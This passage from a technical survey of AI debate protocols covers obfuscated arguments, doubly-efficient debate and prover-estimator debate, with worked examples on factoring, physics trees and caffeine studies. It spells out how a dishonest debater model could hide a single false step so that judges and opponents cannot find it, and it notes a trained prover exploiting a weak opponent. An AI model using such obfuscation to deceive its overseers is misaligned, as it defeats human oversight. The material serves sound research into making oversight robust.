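Counting problems, such as the debate about primes in the previous section, have a similar weakness. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who can count exactly in short ranges but can only estimate in long ones. Suppose both know the exact total for one long range, and Alice claims eight more than that. She estimates the count for each half and raises both estimates equally until they add up to her claim. Bob can only estimate too, so he has to guess which half to dispute, and whichever he picks contains only about half of the surplus. After ten rounds, the disputed range contains on average 8/1,024 of a surplus prime.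 When the range is short enough to count, Alice's figure for it is very probably right.

### Can a judge tell the difference?

Barnes and Christiano did not expect factoring itself to cause trouble in a real debate. Suppose that Bob defends his side by presenting the primality test with a proof that it is reliable. The proof consists of a lemma and an argument that the test never errs if the lemma holds. Alice can reply as Bob did to her, saying that one of the two parts must be wrong but she doesn't know which. Although the two replies have the same form, a mathematician could expect to find any error in the short proof, whereas nobody expects anyone to find a factor of RSA-2048. Bob may well be able to explain this difference to the judge, who could then disregard all arguments that depend on a problem known to be hard.

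Barnes later described the difference more generally, noting that mathematicians have concepts that let them tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, even if a proof written for laypeople would be enormous. A protocol that could detect whether the debaters have such a shortcut would let the judge trust some very large arguments. If factoring is hard, the factoring example therefore proves that obfuscated arguments exist, but it leaves open whether they are common and whether they can usually be detected.

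### A recipe for other questions

Barnes and Christiano believed that a liar could build obfuscated arguments on almost any subject. To defend an answer that may be false, Alice looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be substantive enough to help prove her answer if the judge accepts it when it is false. She then argues that the subclaim is true and that her answer follows from it, and defends both statements in the same way. After many repetitions, she is either defending something true or has collected so many false premises that almost anything follows from them.

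The method depends on the 50% figure. If Alice's answer is wrong, Bob knows that either the subclaim or the inference from it must be wrong. If the subclaim were 90% likely to be true, he could attack the inference and be right nine times out of ten, but at 50% he can do no better than guess.

Formal logic gives an exact version of an obfuscated argument. To prove a false statement F, Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". In logic, a conditional with a false premise counts as true, so exactly one of her two claims is false: the first if A is false, the second if A is true. To defend "A", she picks another uncertain statement B and claims "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". She defends "if A, then F" in the same way with a statement C. Exactly one of these four new claims is false, whether A, B and C are true or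 false.

| What is actually the case | The false claim |
|---|---|
| A false, B true | If B, then A |
| A false, B false | If (if B, then A), then A |
| A true, C true | If C, then (if A, then F) |
| A true, C false | If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) |

Each row has a probability of one quarter. Twenty levels of this produce about a million claims, of which one is false.

The logic example shows how to spread an error thinly across subclaims, but it never produces a claim that a judge could check. Whether B implies A is no easier to settle than whether A is true, and if anyone could settle A, Bob would have known from the start which claim to attack. Factoring avoids this problem because each division is trivial and the only obstacle is how many there are. On other subjects, Alice needs subclaims that leave Bob at 50% for many rounds and then become easy to check. In her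 2025 comment, Barnes thought it plausible that this method does not work for arbitrary propositions, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured.

### The physics arguments

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the recipe with argument trees for three puzzles, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each node is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers to a node's subquestions are supposed to imply its own dishonest answer. In one tree, the false conclusion "It speeds up" rests on two subquestions, both answered "yes". The flaw may be an invalid inference or an answer that is plainly worse than the honest one. At all the early branches, it is unclear which half of the tree contains the flaw.

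An argument from an earlier debate in the same project shows the difficulty on a small scale. The puzzle was whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. The tree below lays out the dishonest side's argument.

- Water squirts further from one pipe than from the other.
  - The pressure is higher in one pipe.
    - By the Bernoulli principle, pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster.
    - Applied to these pipes, the principle gives one of them the higher pressure.
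  - Higher pressure makes water squirt further.

Barnes, who was playing both debaters, believed that without friction the two jets must reach equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual-motion machine. Any correct argument for a difference would therefore have to involve energy loss, and the Bernoulli principle assumes none. So she was fairly sure the argument was wrong, but as the honest debater she could not say which step was false.

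The honest debater might have won with the simpler argument about perpetual motion, but the judge would then have had to weigh one whole case against another. Barnes and colleagues wanted the verdict to depend on one very small claim, because they expected only that approach to work in fields the judge does not understand.

Honest arguments about the same sort of puzzle were no tidier. One argument tree had around 30 nodes when less than half of it had been drawn. Where it reached claims small enough to judge, the debaters' probabilities differed by little, at most about 100% versus 96%. A debater who assumed that exactly one of 25 steps was wrong, without knowing which, would give each step a 96% probability of being right. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

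### How strong the evidence is

Barnes told Filan in a 2021 interview that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that a liar can do this in general. They had written a number of such arguments, looked them over and concluded that a person could become good at it with practice. When a reader asked whether anyone had given the trees to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had done so systematically. Brown-Cohen and colleagues nonetheless cite this work as a case in which obfuscation "emerged naturally", and infer that debates are likely to move towards it in some settings. The Bernoulli debate supports the first claim, but the second is a prediction about training, for which a few arguments between physicists are weak evidence.

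The physics trees also fall short of the definition, because nothing shows that their flaws are infeasible to find. Decades of failed attempts to factor large numbers are good evidence that Bob cannot find Alice's false interval, but there is no comparable evidence for a tree with a few dozen nodes. Barnes and Christiano say that the only apparent way to find the flaw is to look at every node, and an expert could do that in an afternoon. The arguments were too hard for the time and space of a debate, which is enough to make a debate fail. A trained model could write far longer trees than a person, and a trained opponent could search them far faster, so we cannot tell from the human debates which side would gain.

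The debaters were people, which could bias the result in either direction. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that people may be bad at inventing obfuscated arguments, in which case models could be more dangerous liars. But Barnes wrote in 2025 that the honest players may have used poor tactics. If they had relied more on independent lines of evidence, their arguments might have survived a few doubtful steps, and a judge could then have required the liar's arguments to be equally robust.

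Experts sometimes sense that an argument is suspicious. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics, an argument about forces may look suspicious where an argument about energy would be simpler. One reader suggested that the honest debater open a debate about whether the argument is suspicious, but the debater's only reason may be experience with many such problems, which a judge who has solved none cannot check. Barnes would not have known which style of argument to expect in quantum physics.

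Many everyday questions are less vulnerable to obfuscated arguments than factoring is. In a comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a reader notes that the liar has to spread the chance of error over many small claims, which is easy with factors but may often be hard elsewhere. The reply gives the example of searching for the best item of some kind. Alice presents the best one she has found, knowing that a longer search might turn up something better. Bob can win by searching longer because extra effort gradually improves the result, whereas in factoring it brings nothing until it succeeds.

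In June 2025, Irving wrote that studies of debate and similar methods since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes recommended using well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and testing whether they reach the right answer very reliably. Studies that look for a statistically significant gain over a baseline need many debates, so they can devote few resources to each one. The resulting debates are shallow and leave little room for obfuscated arguments.

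### Why only answers in MA can be trusted

If obfuscation is as general as Barnes and Christiano feared, debate loses most of the benefit implied by the 2018 theorem. They had hoped that trained models would learn shortcuts through problems that are astronomically long when written out in human terms, and that a debate would unpack only the few parts in dispute. This works only if Bob knows which part to unpack. If he doesn't, he can do no better than pick parts at random, which a judge could do without him.

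Random checks work for arguments small enough to check completely and for robust arguments, whose conclusions can be wrong only if many steps are wrong. If a false conclusion requires errors in at least 1% of the steps, 500 random checks will find an error more than 99% of the time. But if one bad step in a million is enough to make the conclusion false, 500 checks will find it only about once in 2,000 attempts.

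The complexity class *MA* captures what a checker of this kind can verify. The letters stand for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, sends a single proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time with the help of coin tosses. A yes-or-no question is in MA if it meets two conditions:

- when the answer is yes, there is a proof that Arthur accepts with probability at least 2/3;
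- when the answer is no, Arthur accepts every proof with probability at most 1/3.

If Arthur tosses no coins and never errs, this is the definition of NP. MA therefore contains NP, and it lies inside PSPACE.

In the debate, Alice plays Merlin by supplying the argument, while the judge and Bob, who searches blindly for a flaw, together play Arthur. Barnes and Christiano therefore limit polynomial-time debaters to answers in MA, though they offer this limit as an analogy and do not prove it as a theorem. The analogy depends on Bob usually having no better way to search, and the main evidence for this comes from the physics debates. Debate is restricted further even within MA, because a real Alice, unlike Merlin, has only limited computation with which to find the proof.

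Such a limit still allows arguments far longer than a person could read, because a model trained to imitate human judgment can check the steps. But the arguments may have to be small compared with the computation spent on training. Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions have no argument that is small or robust enough. An expert can often be justified in being 90% confident of a conclusion without being able to write out, in any reasonable time, a case that a layperson could verify step by step. The expert's concepts compress the reasoning, and they may be rules of thumb like those described earlier, supported only by experience. Christiano's example, which Barnes cites, is a model that has learned to translate between two languages without ever seeing a translated text. It may translate well but have no compact argument that its translation of any particular sentence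 is right.

A reader proposed that each debater write out a full argument in terms the judge understands before the debate begins, and that the opponent then quote from it. An honest Bob could search Alice's text for a contradiction or an unsupported step, and Alice could not improvise. The reply was that this works, and is close to how debates would probably run in practice, but only for arguments short enough to write down. Doubly-efficient debate formalizes this restriction, while prover-estimator debate still splits claims into subclaims and asks Bob for probabilities when he cannot identify the flaw.

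## Doubly-efficient debate, where the whole argument is written out

An obfuscated argument works because Bob has to choose which part to attack before Alice has filled in the details. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out every step first, and Bob then looks for a mistake in the finished text. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that an honest debater with limited computation can win this kind of debate even if the opponent has unlimited computation.

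The debate is called doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge must limit their computation. The honest debater may use only slightly more than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge must use far less. One of the paper's motivating examples is a legal contract drafted by a language model. Every passage has to be right, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, but paying lawyers to read a whole contract for a single training example would be far too expensive. The aim is to have a person read only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

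### The protocol

The debate is about the output of a program that runs for T steps. The program can be a list of instructions in plain language, and it can query the human-judgment oracle at some steps. Alice claims the output is yes, and Bob disputes it.

1. Alice writes a transcript of all T steps. Where a step calls for human judgment, she writes the answer she predicts a person would give.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and to the earlier lines it depends on.
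3. The judge reads only those lines and checks the step, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

The paper's main example is a review of research on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised controlled trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks. The remaining instructions cover the statistics for combining the results and explaining how they differ. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" requires human judgment.

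Suppose the search finds 400 studies. Alice writes 20 lines about each, with quotations to support her decisions, and another 2,000 lines of statistics, so T = 10,000. At two minutes a line, a person would need 333 hours to check it all. Bob reads the transcript and objects to line 6,120, where Alice predicts that an expert would find no clear flaw in study 306. The judge reads the passages she quoted and asks an expert that one question. The expert's answer decides the debate, and one answer would also be enough for a review of 4,000 studies.

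### Why limited computation is enough

If Alice's conclusion is wrong, at least one line of her transcript must be wrong given the lines it depends on, since otherwise the last line would be right. Bob can find such a line by checking all 10,000. Each check takes little computation, because a line covers only one instruction or one predicted human answer. Alice may have used a billion times as much computation to construct her lie as Bob can use to find it, but she has to fit it into 10,000 lines that he can check. She could not finish writing the factoring argument in this form, because it would need a line for every possible factor.

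If Alice's conclusion is right, she runs the program once and records what happens. Every line of her record is then correct, so Bob can't find a wrong one however much computation he uses.

The honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, where the log T factor accounts for keeping track of positions in the computation. If a question to the human-judgment oracle is l bits long, the judge needs on the order of l log T steps.

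Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that debaters with limited computation can also carry out the halving debate from the 2018 theorem, as long as the program runs for a feasible number of steps. Alice can take all her midpoints from a single run, and Bob can rerun the disputed parts in about T steps in total. The debaters needed unlimited computation in 2018 because the theorem also covered programs that run for exponentially many steps. The drawback of halving is that the judge has to read whole snapshots of the program's memory, which takes on the order of S log T steps for a memory of size S.

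The paper also restates these results as a game. Alice's payoff is the probability that the judge rules for her, and Bob's is one minus that probability. Because the payoffs always add up to one, the game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. The debater with the right answer has a feasible strategy that guarantees a payoff of 1 whatever the opponent does, so honesty is a dominant strategy for that debater.

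### Predicted and actual human judgments

Both the debaters and the judge can query the human-judgment oracle, but only the judge's queries go to an actual person and take up human time. For its own queries, a debater predicts what a person would say, based on what it learned in pretraining and from earlier debates. After training, the debate still runs but no people take part, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

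The proof assumes that debaters can predict accurately, but not that they report their predictions honestly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate the models' ability. If Bob wrongly expects experts to accept study 306, he will not object to it. The paper also leaves open what happens when the human answers are wrong on some questions.

Alice can also write the plan. Suppose the researcher asks only whether caffeine improves learning, and wants a plan for finding out, a justification of the plan and the result. Alice writes the plan and its justification, and the program then consists of checking the justification and carrying out the plan. This extends the protocol to problems whose solutions a person could verify with a polynomial amount of judgment. These are the problems in NP or, if the check involves chance, in MA, with a human-judgment oracle added. Barnes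 and Christiano had expected debate between bounded debaters to cover no problems outside MA. The bounds on the work required do not include finding the plan.

### A precursor in cloud computing

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, had already used disagreement between powerful machines to check a long computation. A client with a weak computer sends the same job to several servers and is guaranteed to learn the right result if at least one server is honest.

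If two servers return different results, their computations match at the start but differ by the end. The client can ask both for a short fingerprint of the state halfway through. If the fingerprints match, the first difference is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. For a job of 10,000 steps, repeating this about 14 times narrows the dispute to a single step, which the client runs itself. *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (2022) applies a similar search to disputes over blockchain records. The journal version of the original work, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes a prototype for Windows programs that ran efficiently on commercial cloud servers.

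The client can settle the dispute without help because the last step is a machine instruction, whereas the judge in a debate may have to ask a person. The guarantee also relies on one server being honest, but in AI debate the reward has to make a debater honest.

### When people disagree

Experts may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore extend the protocol to an oracle that answers at random, as if each question went to a randomly chosen person. Alice must now predict the probability of each answer. Each step that involves judgment works as follows.

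1. Alice states the probability p that a person would answer yes.
2. Alice gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a fresh copy of Bob, and Bob gets one from a fresh copy of Alice.
3. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum. If the result is at most p, the transcript records a yes, and otherwise a no.
4. Bob can stop the debate and challenge p. The judge then puts the question to a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to p.

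If Bob never challenges a probability, the last line of the transcript decides the debate.

For example, Alice says that three quarters of experts would find a clear flaw in study 306. The two random numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, which add up to 1.43, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.43. Since this is below 0.75, the transcript records a flaw and Alice leaves the study out. The result is completely random as long as one of the two numbers is, so neither debater can control it alone. This solves the problem of the simulated coin from the 2018 paper, because Alice can no longer report heads every time.

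Sampling can only show that Alice's probabilities are roughly right, and small errors may add up over thousands of steps. The theorem therefore requires that the outcome not depend too strongly on these probabilities. A program is *K-Lipschitz* if changing the probabilities of the human answers by at most δ always changes the probability of a final yes by less than Kδ.

In the expanded version of the paper, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) compare two statistics about a population's answers to a yes-or-no question: the average, and whether the number of yeses is odd. Suppose 1,000 people answer, and each answer has a 0.1% chance of being recorded wrongly. The expected average moves by at most a tenth of a percentage point, but the odd-or-even result is wrong 43% of the time. K is about 1 for the average and about 1,000 for the odd-or-even question. They argue that a result this fragile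 is hardly worth computing, because real estimates of human judgment always contain small errors.

The judge needs on the order of K² human answers, and the honest debater needs on the order of K²T log T steps. Every program of T steps is K-Lipschitz for some K proportional to T, but the protocol saves human effort only if K is much smaller than √T. For the caffeine review, √T is 100. Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 if she is honest and right, and at most 2/5 if she is wrong and Bob is honest. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens this gap, and 101 debates would give the right answer about 98% of the time.

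When K is a constant, the number of human answers does not grow with T, but it can still be very large. With K = 1, the formulas in the proof allow Alice's probability to differ from the sample's by less than 1/600, and they require the judge to collect about 20 million answers to settle one challenge. A sharper analysis would reduce that number, but any method needs hundreds of thousands of answers to estimate a probability that precisely. The result shows how the number of answers grows, but a usable version would have to tolerate larger errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean, with different constants.

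### Whether one model could do it alone

In *interactive proofs*, a single powerful prover convinces a weak verifier. The theorem that such proofs cover all of PSPACE holds for computations with explicit code but is false for computations that consult a black box, such as human judgment. It therefore doesn't show that a second debater is unnecessary when the computation relies on human judgment.

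In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) recover part of what is lost. They consider computations whose output stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the human answers change. If Alice's conclusion is false, more than that fraction of her reported answers must be wrong, so the judge can check answers at random. With ε = 1%, 300 checks would find an error about 95% of the time. Alice could still cheat by answering the wrong questions truthfully, so she must also prove that her questions follow from the program. When later questions depend on earlier answers, she must send checksums of all her questions and answers at the start so that she cannot change them later.

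No such method works for every computation. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, which relies on computations whose output depends on every answer being right. For the odd-or-even question, a judge with one prover would have to check all 1,000 answers. With two debaters, Bob points to a wrong answer and the judge checks only that one. This advantage depends on each question having a definite human answer. If the answers are uncertain, K is about 1,000 and debate doesn't reduce the judge's checking either.

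Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally able models, one of which is truthful. The doubly-efficient theorems assume neither. The dishonest debater may have unlimited computation, while the honest debater only has to be able to go through the transcript and predict human judgments. The theorems show that a debater does better by being honest, but they do not guarantee that training will produce a debater that plays honestly.

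### The price of writing everything out

All these guarantees depend on T, the length of an argument a person could check line by line. A model may reach its answer by a much shorter route that no person can follow. In their later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a coding system that would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. A recursive debate would spell out only the part the reviewer questions.

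*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the possible reply that a human-checkable version of the model's reasoning should be only polynomially longer. Human judgment is itself a computation, and if the extended Church–Turing thesis is true, a simple standard model of a computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. But the polynomial could be n¹⁰⁰, which for n = 10 is far more steps than any computer could carry out. For example, justifying one of the rules of thumb described earlier could mean going through the model's whole training set.

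### A second oracle for what the AI knows

The 2024 article adds a second oracle, D, to shorten the transcript. The first oracle, H, still gives human judgments, while D gives the debaters' own quick judgments. Either can return "don't know", but D can answer everything H can, and more. A person could in principle confirm any answer from D by asking H a longer series of questions.

Suppose Alice can solve a problem in t = 1,000 steps with the help of D, and each answer from D takes 1,000 human-checkable steps to justify. Her full written argument could have a million lines, while a two-stage debate needs only 2,000.

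1. Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, including the answers from D.
2. Bob disputes one of those answers.
3. Alice writes out the 1,000 human-checkable steps behind it.
4. Bob points to one of these steps, and the judge checks it with at most one question to a person.

More levels would save even more. With four levels, Alice would write 4,000 lines where the full argument could have a trillion.

Obfuscated arguments become possible again with just two levels. In the original protocol, Bob could predict the human answer on every line. Now Alice can build her argument from 1,000 questions to which D returns "don't know" and make up a yes or no for each. In the worst case, exactly one of her answers is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob has one chance in 1,000 of picking it. To be certain of finding it, he would have to work through the justification of every answer, which takes the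 million steps that the short debate was meant to avoid. The factoring argument has this form, with one question for each interval.

### Problems with planted answers

The article proposes that Bob should be able to expose an Alice who claims to know answers she doesn't have. In the factoring example, he can choose two large primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether an interval contains a factor of the product. He knows the answer because he chose the primes. If the copy answers wrongly, he can move the debate to this new problem, where he can find the flaw at every level. If it answers correctly, he has to dispute a step in Alice's original transcript.

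This works only if Bob can create a problem of the relevant kind together with its answer, and Alice can't tell these planted problems from the real ones. If Bob chooses his primes in an unusual way, for instance, the copy may notice and admit that it doesn't know the answer, while Alice goes on making up answers in the real debate.

Bob cannot always create a suitable problem. A cryptographic hash function makes it infeasible to find an input with a given output. Suppose the task is to find, for a given x, a string w such that x and w together hash to a fixed value, as in Bitcoin mining. Bob cannot choose an x for which he knows a w, because finding even one such pair is infeasible for him too. If each question instead has its own target value, he can choose x and w at random, hash them and use the result as the target.

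Trying to guarantee planted problems by assuming that every kind of problem comes up about as often as its opposite can make an honest Alice fail Bob's test. Under this assumption, Bob could pick a possible solution at random and ask whichever of the two questions it solves, but the opposite of an easy problem can be very hard. For example, software can quickly find a route between two towns that uses at most k roads, but finding one that uses more than k roads without visiting any town twice is as hard as any problem in NP. An honest Alice who can solve every short-route problem would therefore fail, although she never claimed she could find long routes.

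In the discussion below the article, a reader asked why the copy of Alice couldn't answer "I don't know" every time. The reply was that this would count against her only if there were a proof that the planted problems are about as hard as the real ones, and that nobody knew how to usefully define that similarity. By then, the researchers had a different protocol with better properties, in which Bob does not have to plant anything.

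## Prover-estimator debate, where the opponent gives probabilities

In the factoring example, Alice denies that any of ten intervals contains a factor of x. Bob knows that one of them does, but not which one. Recursive debate makes him pick one denial to challenge, and nine times out of ten he picks a true one. Prover-estimator debate lets him report what he knows, which is that each denial is 90% likely to be true. Alice then chooses where the debate continues, but she gains only if she can tell whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and she can't because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

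Brown-Cohen and colleagues call Alice the *prover* and Bob the *estimator*. They compare Bob to a code reviewer, who may be unable to find a bug but can often judge from a program's structure where bugs are likely, and ask for tests. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, though even the programmer may not know where they are. A reviewer can reasonably give it a low probability of working, and the programmer cannot show that this estimate is wrong.

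The protocol appeared in June 2025, and its authors corrected an error in it in July 2026. The corrected version works as follows.

### One round

Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives an opening reward equal to the probability Bob gives to her answer. She also says whether his probability is too high, too low or about right. Each round then has four steps.

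1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims. A simple rule, such as "all of them" or "at least two of the three", determines from their answers whether the claim is true.
2. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over the answers, which means a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of true and false.
3. This distribution implies a new probability for the current claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference, and if it differs in the other direction, she loses it. If she said "about right", she neither gains nor loses.
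4. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

After d rounds, the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to decide. A final check then uses the judge's verdict in place of a new probability from Bob. If the judge needs details of Alice's evidence, a fresh copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies them. The game is zero-sum between Alice and Bob.

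Suppose Alice claims that caffeine improves learning and cites three trials. At least two must support the claim for it to hold, and in fact all three do. Bob dishonestly gives the claim a probability of 40%, and Alice says this is too low. If Bob then admits that all three trials support the claim, his distribution implies that its probability is 100%, and Alice gains 0.6.

Bob can avoid this loss for the moment. He gives a probability of 40% to the combination where all three trials support the claim, and 20% to each of the three combinations where only one trial does. The claim still comes out at 40%, so Alice gains nothing in this round. But each trial fails to support the claim in two of those three combinations, so Bob has given every trial a probability of 60% when the correct probability is 100%. Alice picks one trial and says that 60% is too low.

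Bob has to give a joint distribution because separate probabilities don't determine how likely each combination of outcomes is. If each of three trials has a 60% chance of supporting the claim, the chance that at least two do can be anything from 40% to 90%, depending on whether the trials tend to fail together.

### Stability

Bob reduced his error from 60 percentage points to 40 by spreading it over the three trials. Stability limits how much he can reduce it this way.

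Bob's error on a claim is the distance between his probability and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A decomposition is *ρ-stable* if, for every joint distribution Bob could give, the error it implies for the whole claim is at most ρε whenever his error on every subclaim is at most ε.

For a majority of three true subclaims, ρ is 1.5. If Bob gives each subclaim a probability of at most ε of being false, the expected number of false subclaims is at most 3ε. The claim fails only when at least two subclaims are false, so it fails with probability at most 3ε/2. Bob reaches this limit by giving each pair a probability of ε/2 of being false together, as he did with the trials.

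If a claim requires all q subclaims to be true, ρ is q. Bob can give each subclaim a probability ε of being the only false one, so the claim fails with probability qε. The table compares the two rules when all the subclaims are true.

| Number of subclaims | ρ if a majority must be true | ρ if all must be true |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 9 |
| 99 | 1.98 | 99 |

When a claim is decided by a majority of its subclaims, ρ stays below 2 regardless of how many subclaims there are. Whenever the subclaims affect the claim, ρ is at least 1, because Bob can always put his whole error on a combination that makes the claim fail. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, identify ρ with fractional block sensitivity, which complexity theorists already used.

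Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it natural to require that arguments resting on fuzzy judgments be stable. For example, scientists who combine many studies routinely drop one study at a time to see how much the conclusion changes.

### Why the rewards grow

An honest Alice always continues with the subclaim on which Bob's error is largest. If the decomposition is ρ-stable, that error is at least 1/ρ of the error implied for the whole claim. Bob can therefore shrink his error by at most a factor of ρ per round without giving Alice a reward. To compensate, the protocol multiplies the rewards by ρ from one round to the next.

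Let e₀ be the error in Bob's first probability for the original claim, e₁ his error on the subclaim that Alice picks in round 1, and so on down to e_d, his error on the claim that reaches the judge. In round 1, Bob's new distribution implies a probability for the original claim that is off by at most ρe₁. Alice has correctly predicted the direction, so she gets at least e₀ − ρe₁, which may be negative. The other rounds work the same way.

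| Stage | Honest Alice's expected reward is at least |
|---|---|
| Opening reward | 1 − e₀ |
| Round 1 | e₀ − ρe₁ |
| Round 2, multiplied by ρ | ρe₁ − ρ²e₂ |
| Round 3, multiplied by ρ² | ρ²e₂ − ρ³e₃ |
| … | … |
| Judge's check, multiplied by ρᵈ | ρᵈe_d |
| Total | 1 |

Everything except the 1 cancels, so Alice's total is at least 1 whether Bob admits the truth immediately, delays for a few rounds or lies until the judge overrules him. In the caffeine trials example, her opening reward is 0.4 because Bob gave her answer a probability of 40%. If every split is a majority of three, Bob can shrink his error from 60 percentage points to about one over ten rounds. By then the rewards have grown by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so an error of one point earns Alice the remaining 0.6 she needs to reach 1.

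To keep the largest possible reward at 1, we must divide all rewards by ρᵈ. Alice then gets at least 1/ρᵈ for honest play. If she gives a wrong answer and Bob plays well, her opening reward is close to zero and she gains almost nothing afterwards. The reward gap between honest and dishonest play is therefore about 1/ρᵈ.

At depth 10, with three subclaims per split, the argument has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 leaves. The gap is 1/58 if each claim depends on a majority of its subclaims, but only 1/59,049 if it depends on all of them. The smaller figure is also the chance of finding a single false leaf by picking one at random. The gap is larger under the majority rule because a claim is false only if at least two of its three subclaims are false, so a false conclusion requires at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 false leaves.

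Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training gets a useful signal from this gap after a number of debates proportional to ρᵈ, which would be dozens for the majority rule. This may be optimistic. If the reward in a single debate varies by as much as the largest possible reward, the number of debates needed grows with the square of ρᵈ. That would be about 3,300 debates for the majority rule and 3.5 billion if every subclaim has to be true.

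### The guarantees

The theorem covers yes-or-no questions where the right answer, whichever it is, has a proof that a person could in principle check step by step. Unlike in doubly-efficient debate, nobody has to write out the whole proof.

The *completeness* result assumes that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call provability, and that each of her decompositions is ρ-stable. Her expected reward is then at least 1/ρᵈ against any Bob, however much computation he uses.

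*Soundness* requires neither condition. For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who needs only a limited multiple of her computation and who keeps her average reward to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρᵈ + η.

The allowance η can be arbitrarily small, but a smaller η requires a larger Bob. If ρᵈ is 58 and Alice answers 90% of questions correctly, her average reward is at most 0.9/58 plus η, while an honest Alice would get at least 1/58.

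Together, the two bounds determine what happens in a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds. Suppose that honest play meets both conditions on every question, and that each debater comes within α of the best reward available to it. Alice could have committed to honesty, so her reward is at least 1/ρᵈ − α. Bob could have used the strategy from the soundness theorem, so her reward is also at most the bound above plus α. The share of questions that Alice answers wrongly is therefore at most

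ρᵈ(η + 2α).

To keep this below 1% when ρᵈ is 58, η + 2α must be below about 0.00017. Training therefore has to get much closer to the equilibrium than one might expect from the size of the reward gap alone. If honest play fails the conditions on some questions, those must make up a fraction of all questions much smaller than 1/ρᵈ, because Alice can lose far more on one of them than she gains on a typical question.

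Alice has to be the leader because the proof constructs Bob's strategy to depend on hers. Her honest strategy works against every opponent, so she can commit to it without knowing whom she will face. If she changes her strategy, Bob may need a new one, so the theorem does not show that honest estimation is a dominant strategy for him.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that Alice's average reward can show whether training has worked. If it is close to 1/ρᵈ, she is answering nearly all questions correctly, and if it is well below that, training has failed. This inference is valid only if Bob plays close to his best response. Otherwise, a high reward could mean that Alice has learned to exploit a weak Bob. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report this as one outcome of their attempt to train the protocol.

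### Why a flaw that nobody can find earns nothing

In the factoring debate, Bob has run the primality test, so he assigns probability zero to Alice's claim that x is prime, and her opening reward is zero. As far as either debater can tell, the factor is equally likely to be in any of her ten intervals. Bob therefore assigns each of her ten denials a 10% chance of being the only false one. This is consistent with the zero he assigned to her original claim, so Alice gains nothing in the first round.

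She now has to pick an interval. Bob gives her denial for that interval a probability of 90%, and she can say that this is too low. If the judge could settle the matter immediately, she would be right nine times out of ten and gain 0.1 each time, but she would lose 0.9 the other time. Her average gain would be zero, as it would be if she said that 90% was too high.

Splitting the interval further doesn't help her. Bob divides the 10% chance of a factor among ten smaller intervals, giving each 1%, and so on. After six rounds, he gives her last denial a probability of 999,999 in a million. She still gains nothing on average by betting on it, even though the judge will almost certainly find it true. In the recursive debate, she won 999,999 debates out of a million with the same false argument.

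Each denial in this example is either true or false, so Bob's probability of 90% is far from the truth. It works because Alice cannot give a better one. In the same way, a weather forecaster can say 30% every day and lose nothing to people who bet against the forecast, provided it rains on 30% of days and nobody can tell in advance which ones.

In the general proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider every test that Alice could carry out with little extra computation, including her accusations and her choices of where to continue. They call Bob's probabilities *indistinguishable* from the truth if each test's result, averaged over questions, is almost the same for answers drawn from his distribution as for the true answers.

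Such probabilities make Alice's expected gain in each round almost zero. Her reward depends on the probability that Bob's new distribution implies for the current claim. Computing this reward is one of the tests, so the true answers to the subclaims would give her almost the same reward on average. Those answers imply the true answer for the current claim, so Alice is in effect betting on whether that claim is true, at the odds Bob gave it one round earlier. If she could win this bet on average, the bet would be a test that distinguished Bob's earlier probabilities from the truth.

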